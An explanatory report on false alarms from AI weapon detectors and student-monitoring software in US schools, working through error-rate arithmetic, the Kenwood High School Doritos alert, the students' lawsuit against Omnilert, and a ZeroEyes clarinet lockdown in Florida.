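# False alarms in AI surveillance of schools: weapon detectors and student-monitoring software

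## How school surveillance tools raise alarms, and how their errors are counted

Many American schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for danger. Some use software to search security-camera images for guns, and some screen students for hidden weapons with sensor gates at the entrance. Most track what students do on school accounts and devices, often with software that scans messages and files for signs of violence or self-harm. When one of these tools detects something that resembles a threat, it raises an alert, and a person then has to check whether the threat is real. An alert about something harmless is a false alarm (a false positive). A real weapon or threat that raises no alert is a missed detection (a false negative).

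### The tools

Camera gun detection uses a school's existing security cameras. *What is Omnilalert* (Matthews, 2026) describes one such system, sold by the Virginia company Omnilert. The software scans footage for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. It does not use facial recognition. It sends a notification with video, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon and the alert's status. Omnilert's monitoring staff see the notification first, then the school's security staff, and the system can also notify chosen police officers. A rival, ZeroEyes, employs analysts at an operations center in Pennsylvania.

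Walk-through screening checks students at the door for hidden weapons. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts and sorted the equipment they use. A walk-through detector senses how metal interacts with an electromagnetic field, and an algorithm then tries to tell a phone or a water bottle from a weapon. AI versions, such as the widely used Evolv Express, add camera images and analyze the object's shape, composition and position. The system alerts staff at the gate by drawing a colored box on a screen over the suspected item's location, and they search the student or the bag.

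Student-monitoring software checks both text and files in school accounts. Thousands of districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, according to the Associated Press reporter Lurye (2025) in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. The software scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others, and it can immediately notify school officials and the police. These alerts are harder to verify than a weapon detector's, which a guard can check by opening the bag, because whether a chat message is a threat depends on who wrote it, to whom, and what came before.

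### Why schools buy them

Shootings are the main reason that schools buy weapon detectors. In September 2024 a shooting at Apalachee High School in Winder, Georgia, killed four people and injured seven. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the Georgia House had passed a bill to require weapons detection at the entrances of every public school, and that legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar laws. The Georgia bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, compared schools with courthouses, which the public expects the state to secure even though no checkpoint stops everything. Apalachee students told a legislative committee that the new detectors made them feel safe coming to school.

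Grants help with the purchase but seldom cover all of it. Georgia lawmakers said districts could use existing state safety grants, but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said many districts had already committed that money to school police. The Maryland districts reported an average of $100,000 to buy and set up one AI walk-through unit, compared with $17,500 for one without AI, and a busy entrance needs more than one. Camera software is far cheaper, at about $3,000 a school plus $100 to $300 per camera each year. Over time, staff cost more than either the walk-through units or the software. Each entrance needs two to four people during the morning rush, and the districts named staffing as their largest obstacle.

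Monitoring of student accounts grew as schools gave out laptops. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on digital rights, found in its survey study *Hidden Harms* (2022) that nearly every school was giving students devices. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, describe devices that now arrive with monitoring software installed.

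Federal law also pushed schools toward monitoring. In 2000, Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which applies to schools that get discounts on internet access or internal connections through E-rate, a federal program that makes communications services cheaper for schools and libraries. According to *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a guide from the FCC, the federal communications regulator, these schools must hold a public hearing or meeting, block images that are obscene or harmful to minors, and adopt an internet safety policy that includes monitoring minors' online activities. The guide adds that the act does not require anyone to track internet use, and none of the conditions it lists requires software that reads every chat and essay. Schools seem to have read the law more broadly. Earlier research by the Center for Democracy & Technology found that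 they monitored students mainly to meet what they perceived as legal requirements.

### How widely schools use them

In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, a later report, 89% of teachers said that their school monitors students' online activity, a share that has barely changed since 2021–22. The nonprofit surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 between June and August 2025, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive. Among students, 87% said that their school does this, compared with only half of parents. The survey counts login records and live views of students' screens as well as AI that scans messages, so the share of teachers reporting tools like Gaggle is at most 89%. Of the teachers whose schools monitor students, 39% said that the monitoring continues outside school hours.

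Figures for weapon detectors are much weaker. Blad found that no federal agency tracks the AI kind. The best recent count comes from a spring 2026 Education Week survey, reported in *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026). In that survey, 25% of administrators said their schools or districts use AI camera monitoring for threats or fights, and 21% said they use gates that find weapons without a traditional metal detector. Only 116 district leaders and 41 principals answered that question, so sampling error alone could move the 25% figure by about seven points either way. In the 2025 teacher survey, 36% reported a weapons detection system at their school, but the question did not separate AI gates from ordinary metal detectors.

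In a count of all 24 Maryland school districts, four used AI video analysis in 2025 and six more were considering it. Three used AI gates for daily entry, and none of the others was considering them.

### The path of an alert

An alert passes through several stages, and each can add or remove errors. The first stage is a sensor, which can be a camera, a gate, or a feed of student text. If the sensor captures too little, the tool misses the threat. People at later stages can dismiss false alarms, but they cannot catch a missed threat because there is no alert for them to review.

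A model then scores how closely what the sensor captured resembles the threats in the model's training examples. A score of 0.9 means a strong resemblance. It would mean a 90% chance of a real gun only if someone had checked the scores against what that school's cameras normally capture, which is almost entirely harmless objects such as umbrellas, phones and snacks.

The system raises an alert whenever a score exceeds the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more threats and produces more false alarms. Vendors often call this control "sensitivity", which is easily confused with the statistic of the same name. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that schools can reduce false alarms by turning down the detectors' sensitivity, at the risk of missing weapons. Every school with an Evolv gate makes some version of that choice. Items that commonly set off the gates include spiral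 notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles.

With camera systems, a reviewer at the vendor usually checks the alert next. Matthews reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education examined Omnilert's use in Baltimore County, where the district had put the software in all 165 schools, and found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Some vendors charge extra for this review, so a district may not have it. Gates have no vendor reviewer, and the person who checks the alert may be a teacher or an administrator with an hour to a day of training.

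School staff then decide whether to call the police. The Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) distinguishes officials who review an alert and can cancel it from other administrators who receive the same alert only for awareness. Notifying more people makes it more likely that someone sees a real threat in time, but also that someone acts on an alert a colleague has already dismissed.

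### Counting the errors

Two questions sort every case: was there a real threat, and did the tool raise an alert? The answers make a two-by-two table.

| | Real gun | No gun |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | A: true alert | B: false alarm |
| **No alert** | C: missed detection | D: correctly ignored |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

- Sensitivity = A ÷ (A + C), the share of real guns that the tool flags.
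- False-alarm rate = B ÷ (B + D), the share of harmless cases that the tool flags.
- Precision = A ÷ (A + B), the share of alerts that turn out to be real.
- Base rate = (A + C) ÷ (A + B + C + D), the share of all cases that involve a real gun.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate describe how the tool performs at a given threshold. Precision is the chance that an alert reaching a guard or principal is correct, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the tool.

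Consider a hypothetical school with 1,000 students and 180 school days, where students make 180,000 entries a year and carry a gun on 9 of them. If the school's gate has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags about 8 of the 9 guns and about 9,000 of the 179,991 harmless entries. Its precision, the share of alerts that are guns, is about 0.09%, or roughly one alert in 1,100. If the vendor cut the false-alarm rate fiftyfold, to 0.1%, with the same sensitivity, the gate would flag about 180 harmless entries, and precision would rise to about 4.3%, or one alert in 23.

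| Invented school, one year | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Guns flagged, of 9 | about 8 | about 8 |
| Guns missed | about 1 | about 1 |
| False alarms | about 9,000 | about 180 |
| False alarms per school day | 50 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 4.3% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The better gate is very good by ordinary standards, but about 22 of every 23 alerts are still false because guns are so rare. There are 19,999 harmless entries for each entry with a gun, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, since a gate that caught all 9 guns at a 5% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 0.1%. If students brought guns a hundred times as often, the original gate, with its 5% rate, would have a precision of about 8%. A vendor's result from a test in which half the people carry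 weapons is therefore a poor guide to precision at a school door.

The same arithmetic shows how much human review can help. If a reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and forwards every real gun, precision for the better gate rises from 4.3% to about 82%, because fewer than two false alarms a year get through. In practice, reviewers also dismiss some real guns, and each such mistake lowers the sensitivity of the whole system below that of the software.

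Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, hides nearly all of this. It is (A + D) divided by the total, and D is enormous. In the invented school, an unplugged gate would be right about every student without a gun, which would make it 99.995% accurate, better than both working gates in the table. Looser claims are even less useful to a buyer. Omnilert's *Experts Share the Value of AI Security Technology* quotes Maryland's inspector general, Richard Henry, as saying in a radio interview, "We found that this system works 100% of the time." The sentence could mean that the software ran without a breakdown and sent its alerts as designed. The 100% has no denominator, so it cannot be a sensitivity, a false-alarm rate or a precision.

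### What a school can learn from its own alerts

A school's alert records contain correct alerts and false alarms, which are enough to calculate precision. Measuring sensitivity and the false-alarm rate requires a test, because the records leave out missed guns and the harmless people and messages that the tool passed over. Even precision is hard to find for account monitoring. Lurye found that vendors closely guard their false-alert rates and that the public can see them only where schools keep their own count. In Lawrence, Kansas, where such records exist, officials judged almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts to be nonissues, so precision was a little over a third.

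The figure also depends on which alerts count as real. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to Baltimore County's schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If the 96% filtering rate applies to the same stream of alerts, 10,000 objects flagged by the software led to 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than 4 police calls. Students suing the company describe this as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that some forwarded alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Precision is below 1% if the target is an event that needs police, and higher, by an unpublished amount, if the target is anything a careful guard would want to check.

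Deterrence complicates the count further. Seven Maryland districts told the state that their detectors had made schools safer, and some reported far fewer weapons coming in. If they are right, the table omits students who now leave their guns at home. A detector that halved the number of guns at the invented school would also halve its precision, so it would look worse even though it had kept guns out. However, the Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that these systems reduce incidents, so low precision cannot simply be attributed to deterrence.

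### What a false alarm costs

The harm from false alarms depends on their number and on what each one sets off. At the invented school, 9,000 bag checks of one minute each would take 150 hours of staff time a year. The checks are a nuisance and an indignity, and they may teach staff to let students through without checking, but each false alarm ends when the guard opens the bag. If the school called the police on every alert, armed officers would come to campus about once each school day even with the better gate, nearly always because of a false alarm.

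Officers also receive less information than the staff who called them. They get a report of a person with a weapon, without the model's score or the record of earlier false alarms, so they have good reason to arrive expecting a gun. In October 2025, police at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County responded to an alert that officials had already cancelled and handcuffed teenagers over a bag of chips.

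A real gunman may start firing within seconds, which is the case for calling the police quickly. Camera vendors sell their systems largely on speed. When Baltimore County signed up, Omnilert (2023) promised a "near-instant response at the first sight of a gun". Each human check between the camera and the police takes time, but removing the checks means sending armed officers to many more false alarms.

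## Kenwood High School, 2025: a cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four football players were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home after practice. Omnilert's software flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, as possibly holding a gun. Three officials checked the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived and handcuffed students at gunpoint.

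### From the alert to the handcuffs

Baltimore County Public Schools published a timeline eight days after the incident:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | Kenwood's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
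| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image before the district's officials did. Company spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner that it "closely resembled a gun being held", so the staff verified it and forwarded it within seconds. He blamed the mistake on the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen held it, and said the picture still looks like a gun to most people. Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy. Police showed it to Allen, who thought it looked like a bag of chips. According to BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student’s Bag of Chips for Weapon*, he said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

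The fullest account of the stop comes from the lawsuit that the four students filed a year later, which Simpson (2026) summarized in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. According to the suit, at least six police cruisers pulled up, and eight officers ran toward the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him, then did the same to the other three and went through their backpacks. They found no weapon. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said. Another thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

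Most early press reports described only Allen in handcuffs, so the claim that police handcuffed all four rests on the complaint. Baltimore County Police said at the time that officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Under the district's procedure, the safety department calls the police if it validates an alert, and no one takes further action if it cancels one. Principals get the same alerts for awareness only. The procedure works if only the safety department can pass an alert to the police, but at Kenwood the principal could also contact the school resource officer directly.

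The cancellation went out as a separate text message, and the original alert stayed on recipients' phones. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert text, followed its link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who told her they had already cleared the grounds.

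The students' account is harsher. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says on its *Omnilert* page that the principal sent the school officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active. The two accounts are compatible except perhaps on whether she checked first, because the inspector general's account, as the Banner quoted it, does not make clear whether she tried to reach the safety office before or after she contacted the officer.

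If the students are right about the screenshot, it made the error harder to catch, because an alert's status changes in Omnilert's system when someone cancels it, but a screenshot doesn't update. By the time the call reached the responding officers, it was a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and Simpson notes that they had not seen the cancellation.

Ten of the fifteen people who received the Kenwood alert worked for the county police, and one police official had helped to cancel it. The department therefore had the correct information by 7:06 p.m., but it still sent armed officers after 7:17 because the cancellation never reached the people who took the school officer's call.

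The rules were also unclear to the people who had to follow them. The district's spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer. On the Thursday after the incident, Onijala corrected this, saying administrators are expected to work with central office security staff. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, said the principal had acted independently of the protocol. That is probably a fair reading of the corrected rule, but if the district's own spokesperson could get the rule wrong days later, a principal could easily get it wrong on the night, looking at a picture of what seemed to be a student with a gun. Calling the police is the cautious choice for someone who has seen the alert and missed the cancellation.

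### What the inspector general found and recommended

The investigation began after several people complained to the inspector general's office. Some alleged that the district was running an ineffective system, and others that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of color.

The investigators rejected the popular explanation for the alert, writing that the software "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". It had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Matthews adds that the item's reflective properties played a part. If a hand held at a certain angle around a small shiny object can set off an alert, the error could recur with many other things that students carry. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students' complaint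 contrasts the alert with Omnilert's marketing, which promises that the system can tell a gun from a phone, a tool or an ordinary office item.

The district told investigators that it had trained principals and other administrators in person before switching the system on. The inspector general's office could not verify this, because the district produced no attendance logs. The office found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alert system and had given no individual training.

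The inspector general made three recommendations, all about how people handle alerts:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive them.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- The district should train its executive staff and the county police on the alert procedures twice a year.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations and saw the report as confirmation of its own review. In October, it had agreed with Julian Jones, the county councilman who had asked for a review, to hold annual retraining. Jones, a former fire chief, had told The Baltimore Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points." The district had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

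Sending alerts to fewer people would have been the surest of the three fixes at Kenwood, because the principal could not have passed on a cancelled alert without receiving it. In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert alerts go only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, the district's director of school safety, told the Banner in October 2025 that this is because "Principals are not security experts." He also said the district had had no false positives. But by his account, the team usually sends a principal a picture of the flagged students and contacts their parents if, for example, they were playing with toy weapons. Charles County seems to count an alert about a toy gun as correct, which makes its record look better than Baltimore County's would under a stricter definition. Still, the arrangement keeps such cases away from the police.

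If fewer people receive alerts, fewer might spot a real gun when the safety staff are slow or wrong. At Kenwood, the safety staff finished reviewing the alert in about two minutes, and sending it to others only led to the mistake that brought armed police.

The reported recommendations mostly do not address the police response. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that districts automatically log cancellations in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that responding officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, the cancellation would have been in such a log for eleven minutes when the principal contacted the school officer. The log would have helped only if whoever took the officer's call had connected the report of an armed person to the alert and looked it up, so requiring dispatchers to check matters as much as the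 log.

### Fewer than one alert in a hundred

Baltimore County's school board approved the Omnilert contract in August 2023. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) lists the contract at $2.66 million through May 2027. The inspector general found that the district allocates $560,000 a year in public money to the monitoring service, about $5.09 per student.

Sources differ on how many cameras the system uses. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported 7,000 cameras at the launch and called the deployment the largest of its kind in the country. The district still gave the figure as "over 7,000" in October 2025, while the inspector general counted 9,500. The district may have added cameras, or the larger number may include cameras that the software does not analyze.

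Fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. The inspector general said only that the total number of forwarded alerts was in the thousands. Any alert about a real gun should lead to a call, so unless safety staff mistakenly cancelled one, precision for real guns was also below 1% and could have been zero. Published accounts of the report do not give the number of alerts that involved a real gun.

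This figure is low for alerts that Omnilert's monitoring staff had already checked and chosen to forward, as they did with Kenwood's. An alert that Omnilert's staff had "verified" was therefore weak evidence of a gun. A principal who saw only an occasional alert might not know this, though safety staff who had seen many would.

The software's score was no better a guide. According to the lawsuit, it assigned a 90% probability that a firearm was present at Kenwood. If such scores were accurate, nine in ten alerts scoring 90% or more would be real guns. Since fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required police, alerts with such high scores could have made up at most about 1.1% of forwarded alerts (1% divided by 0.9). Either Kenwood's score was extremely unusual, or schools could not rely on the score as a probability. The district could quickly check by sorting its past alerts by score and counting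 how many in each band were guns.

The word "thousands" also leaves the workload vague. The table below shows what the workload would be for three assumed totals, spread over two years and 165 schools.

| Assumed alerts sent to staff in two years | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day, whole district | 2.7 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Alerts per school, over two years | 12 | 30 | 55 |
| Average time between alerts from one camera, with 7,000 cameras | 7 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
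| Average time between alerts from one camera, with 9,500 cameras | 9.5 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Alerts that required police | fewer than 20 | fewer than 50 | fewer than 90 |

In all three cases, false alarms were rare per camera, and a vendor could fairly call them rare. But the district had them daily, and a principal would see one every two weeks to two months, almost always about something harmless. The totals also suggest that a small trained team could handle every alert in the county, which weakens the case for sending alerts to principals.

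The figure does not show how many guns the system missed. Omnilert's system failed to flag a student's handgun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. Baltimore County could partly check for missed guns by listing every gun that staff or police found on its campuses by other means and checking whether a camera had a view of it.

Some evidence supports the use of Omnilert, but the public cannot examine it. Jones said that the district and the police had shown him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement that quotes him gives no details. Even a handful of real guns caught in two years might justify having a safety office quickly review thousands of alerts, but it would do less to justify a procedure in which any one of those alerts could bring armed officers.

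### The finding of no bias

Allen and the three other students are Black. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" when it flagged him, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. Omnilert has since cited the finding in its defense.

Software that takes no race input can still make more mistakes about one group than another. The Banner describes Omnilert's software as searching camera frames for people and the objects around them, so a person's appearance can affect the image it scores. Skin tone changes the contrast between a hand and a dark object, and a cheap camera may lose the edge between them in poor light. The Kenwood alert came after sunset. If the people holding guns in the training images mostly look or dress alike, the model may also give higher scores to anyone who resembles them. None of this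 proves that the software errs more often with Black students, but a description of its design cannot rule that out.

A single incident cannot rule out racial bias either. Measuring whether one group gets more than its share of errors takes many alerts. Neither the Banner nor WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* mentions any count of alerts by race in the inspector general's report. The company and the district have had the data needed for such a count since 2023.

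A test for racial bias could start with the alert records. If there were 5,000 false alerts in schools where Black students make up 40% of the people on camera, and the errors fell evenly, about 2,000 would involve Black students. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The 40% would be hard to establish because enrollment figures don't measure who appears on camera. Students who stay late for sports, for example, appear on outdoor cameras more than others do, so the comparison would need a random sample of ordinary footage from the same cameras at the same hours.

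A staged test would avoid that problem. Actors with different skin tones could hold the same phones and snack bags in the same poses, in front of the same cameras, by day and by night, with the software set to the district's threshold. A tester would need about 2,300 video clips per group to have an 80% chance of telling a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 2%.

Neither test would cover the people who acted on the alert. The finding about the software's inputs does not apply to Omnilert's reviewers, the principal or the officers, because they could all see who was in the picture. When the report came out, Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. He also still believed that the software was biased, and told WMAR that a Black person walking a dog on school property would set it off but a white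 woman would not. The software test could check his claim about the software. A test of the reviewers could check part of his concern about the people involved, by showing them matched images that differ only in the person's apparent race and comparing how many of each they forward.

In August 2023, Murphy used Maryland's public records law to ask the district for any studies of the software's accuracy or bias, along with audits and training materials (*Omnilert Information Request*, 2023). The district later sent records. After the Kenwood incident, the Black newspaper AFRO reported that the Randallstown NAACP and Associated Black Charities blamed systemic bias and called for AI audits.

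Davis said Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him. Davis's wife, whose first child died of a shotgun wound, could not talk about the stop without crying. The district offered the students counseling, and its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended its use of the software within days, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*.

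### Parkville High School, eighteen days later

On November 7, 2025, police responded to another Omnilert alert in the same district, at Parkville High School. Officers moved students to a supervised area while they searched the building and found no weapon, according to *Incident 1267* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI. Gwilliam (2025), in *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun shuts down*, reported that police arrived at around 5 p.m. and that the principal told families police had ordered the search "out of an abundance of caution". Normal activities then resumed, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

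The district had held a safety update meeting for staff two days earlier. But the reports on Parkville mention no cancelled alert, and if nobody cancelled it, better handling of cancellations would not have helped. If reviewers cannot dismiss an alert, police will come even when everyone follows the rules, and at a precision below 1% some of those alerts will be false. The district still controls the manner of the response. At Parkville, officers searched a building while students waited elsewhere, which disrupted an evening but did not put students in handcuffs.

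### The students' lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County (*Allen, et al. v. Omnilert, et al.*). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law blames a faulty alert and then "a chain of human failures" in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). The students accuse the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully, the school officials of lacking adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. Several claims rest on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights.

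The claim against the police will probably depend on what the officers were entitled to believe. Police generally need reasonable suspicion that a particular person is involved in a crime before stopping them. A school officer's report of an armed person would ordinarily be strong grounds for a stop. But in this case, another member of the same department had already helped cancel the alert that prompted the report, and three of the four students had done nothing except sit near Allen. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop, and that police should not detain students just for being near someone flagged by an alert.

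The claim against Omnilert is the newer kind. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether such companies are liable for false alarms at all. Omnilert can reply that its product passed a doubtful image to the people who were supposed to check it, that they checked it correctly, and that everything that harmed the students happened after they had cancelled the alert. The students can answer that Omnilert's reviewers failed to catch the error and that the company's text messages made the cancellation easy to miss. The inspector general's finding about zoomed images supports the second point.

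In 2025, Omnilert maintained that the process "had functioned as intended." But after the students sued, a spokesman told TMZ that what they went through "should not have happened" and apologized for the fear they and their families felt (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The company did not concede a fault in the software. It stressed that the alert had been cancelled within about two minutes and that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled, and said it would respond in court.

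The district also stood by the system. Onijala told TMZ that the district uses Omnilert in all its schools as one part of a multi-tiered approach to safety. A county spokesperson declined to comment on pending litigation, and the police did not immediately reply to the Guardian's questions, according to Bot Mutiny.

The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or any comparable system, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials deployed the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That wording may be too strong, since the district did have a protocol, and three people followed it correctly.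 The evidence better supports the complaint that the protocol did not bind anyone else who received the alert. By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the claims, and Kenwood was still using the system.

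## A clarinet in Florida and a missed gun in Nashville: camera detection's two errors

At Kenwood, the district's safety staff correctly cancelled a false alarm, but armed police came anyway. Seven weeks later, at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, there was no cancellation because a reviewer at Omnilert's rival ZeroEyes had approved an alert about a clarinet. Camera detection had missed a real gun earlier that year, in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed a classmate in the cafeteria. Omnilert's software ran on one of the cafeteria's cameras, but no alert went out before the shooting.

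### The clarinet

The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes the Florida case based on the police report. On December 9, 2025, police received an alert about a man in camouflage inside Lawton Chiles Middle School with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway," held like a shouldered rifle. The school locked down. An officer searched classrooms but didn't find the man or hear any commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a boy with a clarinet.

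The boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*. He had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. He told the officer he had not known that he was holding the clarinet in a way that could set off an alert. Police took no further action.

"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post. He said that in the image the student appeared to be aiming at a door and strongly resembled a shooter about to act, and that sending police was better than not sending them. The district declined to comment, but its superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the system had worked as intended.

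The alert was still a false alarm, since there was no weapon. The costume supports Alaimo's argument that the reviewer nonetheless made a reasonable call, but the second look weakens it. In the Post's account, dispatchers looked more closely at the flagged image and recognized a possible instrument. If so, the reviewer had the same evidence and missed the instrument. WKMG News 6 instead reports that a review of the school's security cameras revealed the instrument. In that case, the reviewer had too little to go on, and other footage would have helped. Either way, a longer look before the lockdown would probably have prevented it.

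In a letter to families that day, the principal, Melissa Laudani, attributed the lockdown to "an automated system" and to a student holding an instrument "as if it were a weapon", and asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have one. She did not mention that a person at ZeroEyes had approved the alert, or that the student was in costume. The omission of the costume annoyed Ciullo, who thought that ZeroEyes had done its job and that parents were joking about tubas because nobody had told them what the camera recorded. The boy said he was not pretending to have a weapon, so Laudani blamed him for a mistake that the software and an adult had made.

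ZeroEyes had made a similar mistake in 2023, when a high school in Clute, Texas, locked down after the company wrongly reported a person with a rifle.

### One image and a few seconds

On its website, ZeroEyes says that an operator sees an image with a green box around the suspected gun, enlarges the image in less than a second, and then either presses "dispatch" or marks the alert as a false positive. These operators are military veterans and former police officers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that they hold federal and industry certifications, and that the company supported requiring these certifications in state funding bills. The governors of Kansas and Missouri vetoed the bills over concerns that they favored one vendor.

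Much depends on these reviewers. ZeroEyes says in its FAQ that it puts catching guns ahead of avoiding false positives because its analysts will filter out the false ones. The process from detection to alert can take as little as three to five seconds.

A still image does not show what the person did just before or after. Someone carrying a clarinet down a hallway may hold it like a rifle for only a moment, and the software may flag that moment. Video would help but would not prevent every false alarm. Omnilert sends its reviewers a short clip as well as a picture, and they still forwarded the Kenwood alert.

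The reviewer also has lopsided incentives. Chad Marlow, who studies school security systems at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told the Post that someone told by a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds may be critical, "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon." That can be rational. Suppose the reviewer thinks the chance of a real gun is *p*, and counts a missed gun as *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Forwarding the image is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

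| How many times worse a missed gun is than a false alarm | Forward the image if the chance of a gun is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who uses the middle row should forward even an image that is 98% likely to be harmless. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needed police, which suggests that Omnilert's staff either treated a miss as roughly 100 times worse than a false alarm or greatly overrated the chance that each picture showed a gun.

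Alaimo argues that customers want it this way, and that a superintendent or police chief will ask for the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt." That is a fair reason to forward a doubtful image, but not to present it as certain. ZeroEyes tells customers that when they get an alert, "it is a real threat that requires a response." The company promised on one version of its website that human verification "ensures zero false positives", and it makes a similar promise in a flyer on the Iowa legislature's site. On another version of the page, it claims only that verification "minimizes false positives", which is defensible.

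The consequences of the two errors also fall on different people. A reviewer who misses a gun may have to live with a death, while a false alarm affects the students hiding in a band room and the boy an armed officer comes in looking for. A reviewer could in principle weigh those consequences properly, but a choice between two buttons does not encourage it.

A third option, asking the school before alerting the police, would help. ZeroEyes says its analysts call the school after pressing "dispatch", to confirm that staff received the alert, while a colleague calls 911. At Lawton Chiles, a call to the front office might have revealed within a minute that it was a dress-up day. With a real gunman in the hallway, a minute's delay could be deadly, so calling first only makes sense when the image is doubtful. Reviewers would need a way to report how sure they are, which a "dispatch" button does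 not give them.

### Experiments on people who check machines

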